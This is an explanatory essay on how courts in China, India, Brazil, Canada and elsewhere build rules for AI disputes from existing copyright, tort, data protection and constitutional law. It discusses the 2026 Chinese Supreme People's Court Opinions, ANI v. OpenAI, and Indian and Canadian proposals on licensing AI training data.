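# How courts outside the United States and the European Union make rules for AI where no AI statute exists

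## How courts decide AI disputes without an AI statute

Courts in most of the world decide disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) under copyright acts, civil codes, data protection laws and constitutions written for other purposes. In one Chinese case, a user named Tang posted roughly 200 words about part-time work and learning to drive. The platform classed the text as unlabelled AI writing, hid it and banned him for a day. The Beijing Internet Court held the platform liable for breach of contract because it had not reasonably explained its finding, according to the court's summary in the National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

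The court had no AI-specific statute to apply, meaning a law that a legislature passes specifically to govern AI, so it relied on the platform's service agreement. The platform had announced that users must label AI-generated posts, and the court treated that announcement as part of the agreement. The agreement let the platform review posts, and the court in effect required it to give reasons when it did. This is a judge-made rule, meaning one that comes from a court's decision or guidance, usually through a new reading of an older law.

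### What law exists already

China's Supreme People's Court acknowledged that the country has no dedicated AI law when it announced its guidance on AI disputes in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The guidance lists eight laws as its basis, including the Civil Code, the Copyright Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Procedure Law.

China's regulators have issued AI rules for years. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey from the law firm Han Kun, traces them from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, through a 2023 regulation on synthetic text, voices and images, to 2026 measures on AI services that imitate human company. The 2022 regulation requires a service that can sway public opinion to file its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. Labelling requirements for AI-generated content followed in September 2025, according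 to the CADE Project's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*. In the first phase of one enforcement campaign, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, an AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Such rules mostly set out a company's duties to the state before and while it runs a service. They seldom settle who must compensate a person harmed by the service, which is what civil courts have to decide. Zhao makes the same distinction in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, separating administrative duties such as filing and labelling from the courts' task of assigning liability.

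The table lists AI-specific measures in seven countries alongside some of the older law their courts can use. Each entry is current as of the date beside it.

| Country | AI-specific law or regulation | Older law available to courts |
|---|---|---|
| India | Government guidelines without legal force (November 2025); rules on labelling synthetic media (February 2026) | Copyright Act 1957; Information Technology Act 2000; constitutional right to privacy |
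| China | No AI statute (September 2026); binding administrative rules on algorithms (2022), synthetic content (2023), labelling (2025) and human-like services (2026) | Civil Code; Copyright Law; Personal Information Protection Law |
| Brazil | General AI bill, PL 2338/2023, through the Senate (December 2024) and still pending in early 2025 | Civil Code; data protection law of 2018; 1988 constitution |
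| South Africa | National policy framework without legal force (August 2024) | Copyright Act 1978; Protection of Personal Information Act 2013; 1996 constitution |
| Kenya | National strategy without legal force (March 2025) | Data Protection Act 2019; 2010 constitution |
| Canada | Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed (January 2025); directive on automated decisions by federal departments (2019) | Copyright Act; federal privacy law of 2000 |
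| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for self-driving vehicles only | Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988; Data Protection Act 2018 |

Some of these countries may yet adopt an AI statute. Brazil has a bill for a general one, which *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), relying on sources from early 2025, treats as awaiting adoption. China's planning agency called in July 2026 for faster work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. South Korea already has a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, according to that month's issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

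### How a judge fits AI under an older text

The most common method is statutory interpretation. A judge breaks an existing legal rule into its elements and asks whether the new facts satisfy each of them. The choice of rule can change the outcome, as another Beijing Internet Court case shows. A company turned videos by a blogger named Liao into templates and charged customers to replace his face with another. The court rejected Liao's claim that this violated his right to his portrait, because a portrait must point to a recognisable person and only make-up, costume, lighting and camera work remained once his face was gone. But it upheld his claim over his personal information, because the software had to collect and analyse his features to swap the face and he had never consented. It awarded him an apology and damages.

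Where no specific rule fits, a judge can turn to a general clause on civil wrongs (torts). Article 1165(1) of China's Civil Code makes a person who wrongfully harms another through fault liable for the damage. Under this kind of rule, called fault liability, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the claimant generally has to prove that failure. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. Chinese law also has an intermediate form, presumed fault, under which the defendant must prove that it was not to blame. Zhao explains that the Supreme People's Court made ordinary fault the default for AI harms so that a young industry would not face excessive liability.

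A voice actor's suit in the Beijing Internet Court shows how a court applies a fault rule. His recordings passed from a media company to a software company, which made a synthetic voice from one of them, and the product then reached other firms through a cloud service and resellers. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay damages. It found three firms further along the chain free of fault and awarded no damages against them, though one still had to apologise. A fault clause cannot go out of date because it mentions no technology, but with no legislated standard, a judge has to decide what reasonable care means for a company that builds or sells a model.

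Judges and court officials also reason by analogy. Under existing Chinese law, the operator of a website that hosts other people's posts must act after a valid notice from the person harmed or share liability. The 2026 guidance extended this rule to companies that offer generative AI. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, People's Court Daily, gives the drafters' justification, which is that harm through generative AI closely resembles harm through older online services. The resemblance is open to doubt, because a generative model produces the harmful content itself, whereas a website hosts what a user wrote.

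Judges can also decide AI disputes under constitutional rights, especially when a public authority uses the technology or when no ordinary statute protects the interest at stake. India's Supreme Court held in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017) that the constitution protects privacy, although the text has no article on it. Kenya's constitution protects privacy expressly. Brazil's gives litigants direct access to the Federal Supreme Court on a broad range of constitutional matters, as Belli and colleagues describe. In the related process of judicial review, a court examines whether officials acted lawfully and fairly. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) cites *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), in which an applicant challenged a visa refusal because immigration staff had used a software tool called Chinook. The court upheld the refusal because a human officer had made the final decision.

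Courts also make rules about their own proceedings, and they rarely need a legislature to do so. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on the use of AI in judicial work in 2022, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, regulates their AI systems by resolution. Procedural rules can decide who wins a case, for example when a novelist suspects that a developer copied her books but cannot inspect its servers. Under the 2026 guidance, Zhao writes, a Chinese court may require a developer that denies copyright infringement to produce evidence of its data sources and training records.

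### How far each kind of judge-made rule binds

In common-law countries such as India, Kenya, Canada and the United Kingdom, the reasoning the highest court needed to reach a final judgment binds the courts below it. Remarks made in passing carry less weight. A foreign court may find the judgment persuasive but does not have to follow it.

Brazil has a civil-law system, in which codes carry more weight than judgments, but the gap has narrowed. According to Belli and colleagues, the Federal Supreme Court can give its decisions general force through binding summaries of settled points and through "general repercussion" rulings, which decide a legal question once for every lawsuit that depends on it. Lower courts and administrative bodies must follow both but do not always do so, and the court receives a growing number of complaints about disregarded precedents. The court also issued 115,563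 opinions in 2024, so a single opinion on AI may settle much less than a foreign reader would expect.

China has its own system for ranking cases. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on a specialist blog, puts "guiding cases" at the top. The Supreme People's Court's judicial committee approves each one, and judges deciding cases with similar facts should refer to its main points, which makes guiding cases binding in practice. "Reference cases" come next; an official database launched in early 2024 held 5,216 of them by late December 2025. "Typical cases", the oldest form, are edited summaries used to signal policy to lower courts and teach the public. No authoritative document sets their rank.

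In 2025 China's Supreme People's Court issued 641 typical cases, 20 guiding cases and 15 formal judicial interpretations, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). The court's president, Zhang Jun, prefers typical cases because they are quick to produce and easy to understand.

Tang's victory over the platform ranks low on this scale because the Beijing Internet Court published it as one of its own typical cases. The National Law Review cautions that such cases may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court also selects them. The Supreme People's Court did select the voice actor's case, so that case carries more weight than Tang's, but less than a guiding case.

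Unlike all of these, an interim injunction is made before the court has decided who is right, and it forbids or requires certain conduct until the case ends. Common-law judges commonly ask whether the claimant has an arguable case, whether money could repair the harm later, and which side would suffer more from a mistaken order. Any view of the law they form at this stage is a prima facie finding, which can be reversed at trial. The order binds the parties, who risk punishment for contempt if they ignore it, but its reasoning gives later courts little to rely on. If the parties then settle, that provisional view may be the only one a judge ever gives on the point.

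### The Chinese Opinions of September 2026

A court can also make rules without a case before it. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law, which took effect the same day. The document has 24 articles in five parts: two on principles, nine on civil wrongs, five on intellectual property, four on procedure and crime, and four on cooperation and further guidance. The court describes it as the first set of rules on AI disputes from any country's highest judicial body.

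Zhao writes that the Opinions create no new law but carry considerable practical authority. They are neither a statute nor a formal judicial interpretation, which the court normally uses to settle how judges should read a law. A Chinese claimant must still base the case on the Civil Code or another enactment, and the Opinions indicate how the judge is likely to read that law.

The court had reasons to choose the weaker form over a judicial interpretation. Judicial interpretations are meant to last and are often slow to draft, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026). A commission of the national legislature also reviews them and may require changes, as the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law* explains. Guidance was needed urgently because Chinese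 courts had reached different results in similar disputes, including two much-publicised cases over false statements by AI systems, of which the provider won one and lost the other.

The drafting group began work in 2025. It studied earlier cases and foreign law, and it consulted local courts, government departments, industry and selected scholars. The Supreme People's Court Monitor reports that the group did not consult the general public. The judicial committee approved the text after asking for additions, including protection for the likenesses of the dead. The drafters left out two questions that proved too divisive, though both are among the costliest for a company planning a product: whether copyright can protect AI-generated content, and whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters said that leaving these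 questions out does not mean no law applies to them. They plan to guide lower courts on both through reference cases and an internal question-and-answer service, and to write a rule once they have enough experience.

### How a model learns, and what claimants complain about

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer gathers text, much of it from the web, and cuts it into short pieces. The model predicts each piece from those before it, a task Belli and colleagues describe as predicting the next word from the preceding context. Software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. This repeats over trillions of pieces. Developers then train the model further, for example on answers that people have rated. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such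 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are known as frontier developers.

叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), also of Han Kun, point out that during this process the developer loads works, analyses them and stores them on servers. They think a Chinese court may well treat this as unlawful reproduction, but this is a law firm's forecast, and the Opinions leave the point open.

A trained model can sometimes reproduce a passage or picture from its training material almost exactly, especially one that appeared there many times, even though the model does not contain a library of that material. This is called memorisation, and it matters in court because it gives a claimant visible evidence of copying and raises the question of whether the model's parameters are themselves a copy.

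In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches the web or a database when a user asks a question, gives the documents it finds to the model, and has the model write an answer from them. The model's parameters do not change. If a chatbot paraphrases a newspaper article on the morning of publication, it almost certainly retrieved the article, since the model finished its training earlier. Retrieval can also tie answers more closely to a reliable source, although Belli and colleagues stress that existing methods do not eliminate errors.

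These mechanics lead to two kinds of complaint. A training claim alleges that a developer unlawfully copied or used material to build a model. An output claim alleges that what the model produced for a user was itself unlawful, because it copied a protected work, defamed someone or imitated a voice. A training claim depends on records that the developer holds, while a saved answer may be enough to start an output claim. The two claims may also arise in different countries, because a developer can train a model in one country and serve users in another. The possible defendants in an output claim include the business that offers the model and the user who typed the request. One lawsuit can contain both kinds of claim. *ANI v. OpenAI*, a news agency's suit in the Delhi High Court, does, and so did the voice actor's suit, which concerned both the use of his recording and the synthetic voice made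 from it. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) dates the ruling in the voice actor's case to April 2024 and calls the case China's first over an AI-generated voice.

### How many such cases there are

AI on Trial, a dataset that Assunção presented in May 2025, is the broadest count in this field, with 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions. It includes only cases that involve direct or materially significant use of AI, not those that mention it in passing. Each case was classified by hand, and its entry gives the jurisdiction, the court or authority, the issue, the year and a short summary with excerpts from the main decisions.

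The largest category is the legal profession, with 92 cases, followed by intellectual property with 56 and the use of AI by public administrations with 49. Together these three categories make up 39.4% of the total. Cases on the legal profession rose from three in 2021 to 32 in 2024, with another 28 on file in early 2025. Intellectual property cases rose from fewer than five a year before 2022 to 27 in 2024, mostly because of generative AI. Cases on public administrations' use of AI date back to 2014 and peaked at 13 in 2023.

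The dataset covers the United States and the European Union, so its totals do not describe courts elsewhere, and it counts rulings by data protection authorities and other regulators alongside judgments. The legal profession category is broader than its name suggests. It includes an animal cruelty case from Washington, D.C., that was not a dispute over AI, but in which the judges cited ChatGPT while discussing what counts as common knowledge. Assunção does not explain how she searched for cases, and countries whose courts publish little online may well be underrepresented. The count also stops about sixteen months before the Chinese Opinions. It is good evidence that AI disputes were multiplying and of what they were about, but it is not a reliable measure of how often any one country's courts hear them.

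## The view that courts can make adequate rules from existing law

Some lawyers, judges and officials think the rising number of AI disputes does not call for an AI-specific statute. In their view, courts can apply existing law, and the decisions will build up into rules that companies can follow and injured people can use. Supporters of this view have to show that interpretation can fill the gaps in existing law and that judges can correct a bad rule before it does much damage, but not that judges write better rules than legislatures.

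Hardly anyone defends this view in full. A Canadian law professor, an Indian legal blog, China's highest court and, until recently, the Indian government have each argued for parts of it, often with reservations about the rest.

### What existing law already protects

Supporters of this view argue that laws on defamation, copyright and personal data protect people's interests without specifying which technologies might harm them. A false accusation, for example, injures a person's reputation whether a newspaper or a chatbot produced it.

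India's government took this view in late 2025. A committee appointed by the IT ministry concluded in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could govern AI applications. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law, given its assessment of the risks at the time. A minister told parliament the same thing a month later, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

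This gives judges only limited support. The committee expected sector regulators, not courts, to do most of the enforcing. It also thought the Copyright Act might need amending to allow large-scale training, and the rules classifying digital platforms needed an update. The government's later summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), called for an urgent review of gaps in the law, including who is liable along the chain from developer to user and how developers may use copyrighted material. The Delhi High Court was already hearing ANI's suit against OpenAI over training when that summary appeared.

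The government has since changed its mind. S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, who had signed the foreword to the guidelines, said in July 2026 that existing law had been adequate so far but that the time had probably come for separate legislation (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). By October his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was late. Krishnan's change of mind weakens the claim that existing law is enough, but it does not show that judges have applied that law badly, since he did not complain about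 any court ruling.

Si Yanli, deputy director of the research office at China's Supreme People's Court, defended extending an existing rule, the notice rule for websites, to generative AI. She said that a provider can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every result, but can act once someone complains, according to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026). Her argument partly answers the objection that a model, unlike a website, writes the harmful text itself. But it holds only while providers cannot check their output, and automated filters may change that.

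### Reading old rights broadly

Existing law covers more cases if judges interpret it broadly. The leading example concerns fair dealing, a copyright defence in India, Canada and the United Kingdom that allows fair use of a work for purposes named in the statute. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court found, prima facie, that OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training was fair dealing, and it refused an interim injunction. Justice Amit Bansal drew on *CCH Canadian* (2004), a case about a law library's photocopying service in which Canada's Supreme Court described fair dealing as a users' right.

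SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on an Indian intellectual property blog, welcomes the decision for protecting users' rights. It argues that the Copyright Act is a bargain that gives authors control over some uses of their work and reserves others for the public. Earlier Indian judgments had read the defence to copyright infringement in light of free expression. In the post's view, the Delhi court went further by treating the defence as a right that the Act itself confers. If that is correct, a judge who permits training is enforcing part of the statute, which helps to answer the objection that the judge has invented an exception and made law that parliament should make.

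In *From CCH to ChatGPT*, written shortly after the Delhi ruling, University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist argues that the Canadian government should let AI copyright cases work their way through the courts rather than follow a parliamentary committee's April 2026 recommendation that developers obtain consent before training on copyrighted works. He objects that the recommendation would override fair dealing by adding a duty to ask first, which the Copyright Act does not contain. Canada's largest news organisations are already suing OpenAI in Ontario, and their suit has survived a challenge to the court's power to hear a case against OpenAI.

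Geist goes too far in thinking that Canadian law has now proved it can handle AI and copyright. An Indian judge has shown that a Canadian precedent about photocopies can be extended to a language model. But as Geist acknowledges, that decision is provisional and likely to be appealed, and no Canadian court has ruled on fair dealing and AI training. A Canadian judge may decline to extend the precedent that far.

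How much courts can do without a new statute also depends on how loosely the existing one is worded. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises a commentary by officials of China's Supreme People's Court on the court's 2026 Opinions, including an objection that China's fair-use provisions leave no room for training on other people's works. If the objection is right, a Chinese judge could not permit unlicensed training as fair use, and only a change in the legislation could. Indian judges have more room, because their statute covers "private or personal use, including research" and leaves them to decide what counts as research.

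### Facts, correction and delay

Supporters also argue that a judge can examine a particular system and hear each side attack the other's evidence, while a legislature has to write one rule for many systems, including some that do not exist yet. Under the Chinese Opinions, a copyright owner must first show that the AI service generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce its training records. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that the developer carries this burden because outsiders cannot obtain the evidence.

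Judges can also ask independent advisers for help. The Delhi High Court appointed two *amici curiae*, who assist a court without representing either party. Geist credits one of them, Professor Arul George Scaria, with the framework that the court used to analyse fair dealing.

If a rule turns out badly, a higher court can reverse it and later courts can refine it. Chinese courts have been refining their approach to copyright in AI-generated content. They came to demand records that prove a user's own aesthetic choices, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*. The Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim in September 2025 because the claimant lacked complete records of how the content was generated. Two months later, a Shanghai district court held that list-like prompts were mere ideas, which copyright does not protect. This kind of refinement disadvantages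 people who acted before the courts spelled out what they wanted, because courts usually apply a new reading of the law to past conduct, whereas a statute can give notice of a new requirement.

Fault liability can adjust without any change in wording. Under the Opinions, as set out in the Supreme People's Court's announcement, a Chinese judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care must consider what the developer did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. As safeguards improve, developers must do more to satisfy the same clause. The court also wants judges to consider the differences between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones.

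This flexibility can favour companies. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) describes the March 2026 report to the national legislature by the court's president, Zhang Jun, who said that Chinese courts had grasped the "margin for error" in technological innovation. His report cited a case in which a court found that a generative AI service's mistake was not an infringement, because the developer had exercised due diligence and the claimant had suffered no actual harm. The Opinions also instruct judges to encourage exploration and tolerate failure. A claimant could reasonably wonder whether a judge following that instruction starts out neutral.

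The Chinese court has deliberately put off making some rules. MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* reports that Li Jian promoted a cautious, case-by-case approach during drafting. The Opinions are similarly cautious and leave open the two copyright questions, on AI output and on unlicensed training. According to the commentary that 安 summarises, some participants in the drafting thought a single rule on training would be a mistake because training differs so much in kind and purpose.

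Waiting for judges to gather experience has drawbacks, because developers go on training in the meantime and a later ruling that they needed permission would arrive after the models were in use. Courts also learn little from disputes that settle. China at least has many related cases. Zhao reports that its courts concluded 908 cases on data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before. That count is not limited to AI, so it does not show how many of the cases would help with the two open questions.

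### The prediction that courts will agree

A more ambitious version of the view holds that courts in different countries will converge on outcomes, reasoning or remedies without a treaty on AI. Geist does not predict this, but his account of the Delhi ruling contains most of the reasons to expect it.

One ground for this view is the Berne Convention, an 1886 copyright treaty that most countries have joined. Article 9(2) lets a country permit copying in certain special cases if the copying does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. According to Geist, the Delhi court based its questions about fairness on this article. But the article only limits exceptions and leaves each country to decide whether to create them, so one country could permit training, another could require a licence, and both might comply. The treaty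 also has no bearing on defamation, personal data or most disputes about deepfakes.

Courts in different countries also face many of the same defendants and the same technology. News publishers are suing OpenAI in both India and Ontario, and a model learns from an article in the same way in both places. Lawyers can reuse arguments, and a judge can check a company's explanation against what it told a court elsewhere. This could help courts reach the right answer more quickly. But several courts could also make the same mistake if a well-funded company gives each of them the same incomplete explanation and no claimant can afford to test it.

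Judges also read foreign judgments, as the Delhi court did when it used *CCH*. But the court wrote three questions of its own instead of adopting the six fairness factors from that case or the four factors that American courts use for fair use. Another court could accept that fair dealing is a user's right, apply a different test of fairness and decide against the developer.

Geist also observes that courts around the world have generally dismissed claims over model outputs because claimants struggle to prove reproduction. This agreement on outcomes may not last, since a claimant with a clear example of memorisation would present a different case.

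Courts in three regions of China have agreed on a narrower question without an AI statute. They agreed that an AI platform does not directly infringe copyright when users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the result, and that platforms need not screen users' inputs in advance, according to *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026). But these courts apply the same national laws under the same supreme court, unlike courts in Delhi and Toronto, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether courts in different countries will agree.

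### What would count against the view

Contradictory rulings on similar facts would be evidence against this view. Judges who apply differently worded statutes may properly reach different results, but opposite readings of nearly identical words, in suits over the same model, would be much harder to justify. When Chinese courts disagreed over false statements by AI systems, the Supreme People's Court issued general guidance instead of waiting for appeals to settle the matter, which suggests that case-by-case correction was too slow even within one legal system. India and Canada have no shared higher court that could issue such guidance if their courts disagreed.

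A court may also base a rule on a weak or one-sided record. BananaIP, an Indian intellectual property firm, points out that some of the articles ANI offered as proof of memorisation appeared after the relevant models' training cut-off dates, so they could not prove it. According to Geist, ANI had not pleaded retrieval as a basis for infringement and offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue. Another publisher might win under the same law with better evidence, and an interim ruling does not formally prevent that. But SpicyIP, which supports the decision, notes that interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have far more influence than their formal status suggests. Later judges could therefore follow a rule that results largely from gaps in ANI's case.

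The Delhi court gave weight to the public benefit of ChatGPT, including for the many Indian users who do not pay for it. Its reasoning relied on free access, but its refusal of an injunction did not oblige OpenAI to maintain that access. The same SpicyIP post argues that policymakers should consider whether to require developers to keep free versions available or to release models that others can build on, a question that a lawsuit between two companies is badly suited to answer.

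Finally, a well-reasoned ruling achieves little if the defendant can ignore it. The best evidence of compliance is whether developers that lose pay damages, remove material or change their models, and whether they do so only in the country where they lost. A company's willingness to defend a suit is weaker evidence, because the company may expect to win. OpenAI has contested the Indian and Ontario proceedings, but neither court has decided the training claim against it, so it is not yet known whether OpenAI would comply with a ruling that it lost.

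## The view that legislatures should decide, and the view that national rulings bind little

The Delhi High Court's provisional ruling of July 2026 dealt with one news agency's application against one developer. But whether a company may train a model on other people's work without paying matters to novelists, photographers and film composers across India, most of whom will never sue anyone. For this reason, critics of judge-made rules argue that legislatures should write the rules for AI. Other critics doubt that it matters much who writes a country's rules, because the companies concerned build their models in other countries.

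### What a court cannot set up

A judge works from the evidence and arguments put before the court. She can order a developer to stop, pay or hand over records, but she cannot set up an agency to inspect developers nobody has sued, or a fund to pay authors who never came to court. She usually acts after the copying has happened. Deciding who should share the gains when a technology makes money partly from other people's work is also a political choice, and voters can remove a parliament that chooses badly but cannot remove a judge.

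The Delhi ruling gives these critics some support. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Bansal thought it "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources. The judge also thought an injunction would hold back the models that Indian companies are developing. These are predictions about an industry, and ANI's dispute with OpenAI was a narrow basis for them. But a court deciding whether to grant an injunction has to consider who would suffer from a mistaken order, and it cannot make the parties wait for parliament to act.

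### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

The most detailed alternative comes from a committee that India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up in April 2025. The committee heard from more than thirty organisations, including music societies, publishers, Google and OpenAI. The committee knew about ANI's suit, but its December working paper, DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), concludes that waiting for the courts to finish "may not be optimal".

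The committee's main reason was that fair dealing is a defence that each developer has to prove on the facts of its own case, so the committee thought even an amended fair dealing clause would leave developers uncertain. The Delhi ruling supports this to some extent because, as Thyagarajan points out, it does not establish that developers never need a licence for training.

Under the proposal, parliament would add a mandatory blanket licence to the Copyright Act. A developer could train on any work it had lawfully accessed, without asking, and the owner could not refuse. The developer would still have to pay to get past a paywall. It would owe nothing for training until it earned money from the model, and would then pay a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue from that model every year. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and anyone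 affected could challenge the rate in court.

The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. Each developer would file a form describing the kinds and sources of data it had used. The collective would divide the developer's payment among classes of work, such as text, music and film, in proportion to their use in training. One organisation for each class would then pay the creators who had registered their works with it, including those who were not its members. For classes with no such organisation, the collective would hold the money for three years and then move it to a welfare fund.

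The DPIIT committee did not propose a percentage, but it cited a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. Suppose a developer paid the same rate on 10 billion rupees of revenue from a model, and other people owned 60% of its training data. The full royalty would be 200 million rupees, but the committee suggested an adjustment for a developer's own data, which would cut it to 120 million. If half of the outside data was text, writers and publishers would share 60 million. If that were split equally among three million registered texts, each text would earn 20 rupees. Apart from the 2% rate, the inputs are invented, but they show why the number of registered works would matter as much as the rate.

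A court could not set up most of this. It could order OpenAI to compensate ANI, or perhaps to deposit money until trial, but it could not set a rate for the whole industry or collect payment for a folk singer who had not sued. The committee also wanted developers to pay for models they had already trained and were earning money from, so that newcomers would not face a cost that established companies had avoided.

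Other parts of the DPIIT committee's proposal need no legislature. For example, if an owner sued for unpaid royalties and the developer denied using anyone else's material, the developer would have to prove it. China's Supreme People's Court introduced a similar burden of proof through guidance. The committee also left several matters to judges, including whether developers had obtained their past training data lawfully and when to grant an injunction.

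### Where the court and the committee disagree

The court and the committee both think it impractical for a developer to negotiate with every owner. The committee estimated that the internet may hold material from a billion owners. Justice Bansal's objection to "licenses from multiple sources" therefore applies to individual negotiation, but not to a single licence that owners cannot refuse and that developers pay for only once the model earns money.

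The court and the committee disagree about payment. If training is fair dealing, as the court provisionally held, the developer owes the owner nothing. The committee rejected free use because it expected AI output to compete with the works used in training, leaving people with less reason to create new ones. It cited Harvard Business Review figures showing a 30% decline in writing jobs after ChatGPT launched and a 17% drop in image-creation jobs after image generators appeared. ANI, as a claimant, had to prove its own losses and had not done so, whereas a committee can consider losses across a whole economy. But copyright is concerned only with copying, and a fall in demand for writers does not show how much of the loss came from copying their work rather than from a cheaper way to produce text.

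The proposed licence and fair dealing may also treat pirated material differently. The committee's licence would cover only works that the developer had lawfully accessed. According to SpicyIP, Professor Scaria, one of the independent advisers in the Delhi case, told the court that the Act's exceptions do not generally require lawful access and mention it only in particular clauses. If he is right, fair dealing could protect some training on pirated copies that the licence would not cover.

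The two sides do not contradict each other on the existing law, because the committee did not decide whether training already infringes copyright. Parliament could require payment even if the court's reading of the law is correct. ANI is challenging that reading on appeal, arguing that India's Act provides for fair dealing, not the broader American defence of fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

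### Objections to the licence

The proposal has opponents in both the technology and content industries. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted developers to be free to train on lawfully accessed works without paying, unless the owner had opted out. Every content-industry group the committee consulted wanted voluntary licences, which would let owners refuse or set their own price.

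Rights holders have raised similar objections in Australia, where they understand that the government is considering compulsory licences among other options. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry bodies, wrote to the prime minister in November that such schemes would pay creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and end the market in voluntary licences. The invented example above shows how that could happen to an author. The coalition also argues that the options would put Australia in breach of its treaty obligations. This is a weaker reason to leave the matter to courts, because a licence that pays authors should be easier to defend under the Berne Convention than a ruling that lets developers copy without paying.

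A fixed rate can also be hard to correct. The DPIIT paper acknowledges that the US Copyright Office raised this objection to compulsory licences and preferred collective bargaining. In response, the committee proposed a review every three years. It also admitted that setting a rate under India's existing compulsory licences for broadcasting takes years.

Legislation has been slow in India too. In December 2025 an official said that a second working paper, on the ownership of AI output, would follow in about two months and that an amendment to the Copyright Act was likely after that. By October 2026 the committee had gone quiet and the second paper did not exist, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The committee had not wanted to wait for the court, but the court ruled in the meantime. Hindustan Times reported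 in December that the IT ministry had cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay to its own paper on a possible AI law, although the speed of the technology is one of the usual arguments for legislating.

### Canada's proposal for consent

*Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries*, which the Canadian parliament's Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage published in April 2026, would give owners the power to refuse that the Indian proposal takes away. Its lead recommendation rests on the "ART principle" of authorization, remuneration and transparency, as Stephens (2026) notes in *Like Wasps at a Picnic*. The committee asks the government for a "clear opt-in consent requirement", so that nobody could use a work for data mining or model development without the creator's prior authorization, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI content should be labelled*.

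Michael Geist, who gave evidence to the committee, objects that the recommended consent rule would override fair dealing. That is a reason to think the rule unwise, but not a reason for parliament to stay out of the matter, since amending the Copyright Act is parliament's job. If Canadian courts decide that training is not fair dealing, the rule would not take away any right that developers now have.

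Geist (2026) also argues that models are only as representative as the data behind them, so a rule that keeps Canadian works out of training would make Canada less visible in the systems people increasingly use to find information. He says the committee acknowledged this concern and then made a recommendation that would worsen it. The size of the effect depends on how many owners would agree to license their work. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, News Corp and Le Monde, among others, so large publishers can evidently reach terms. A poet with two small-press books is unlikely to receive an offer, and under a consent rule her work would be left out of training.

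In recommendations published by the House of Commons of Canada, the committee proposed that an advisory council, rather than parliament, work out how much human involvement an AI-assisted work needs before copyright protects it. Like China's highest court, the committee preferred to put that question off.

### Rulings that stop at the border

A Canadian consent rule would have little effect on a developer that copied Canadian books in Singapore. Singapore's Copyright Act lets companies with lawful access to works copy them for computer analysis, including for commercial purposes, and a contract cannot remove that permission. The United Kingdom's equivalent exception covers only non-commercial research. Judges in London and Singapore could therefore reach opposite results on the same facts, even if each read their own statute correctly. The DPIIT paper describes both laws.

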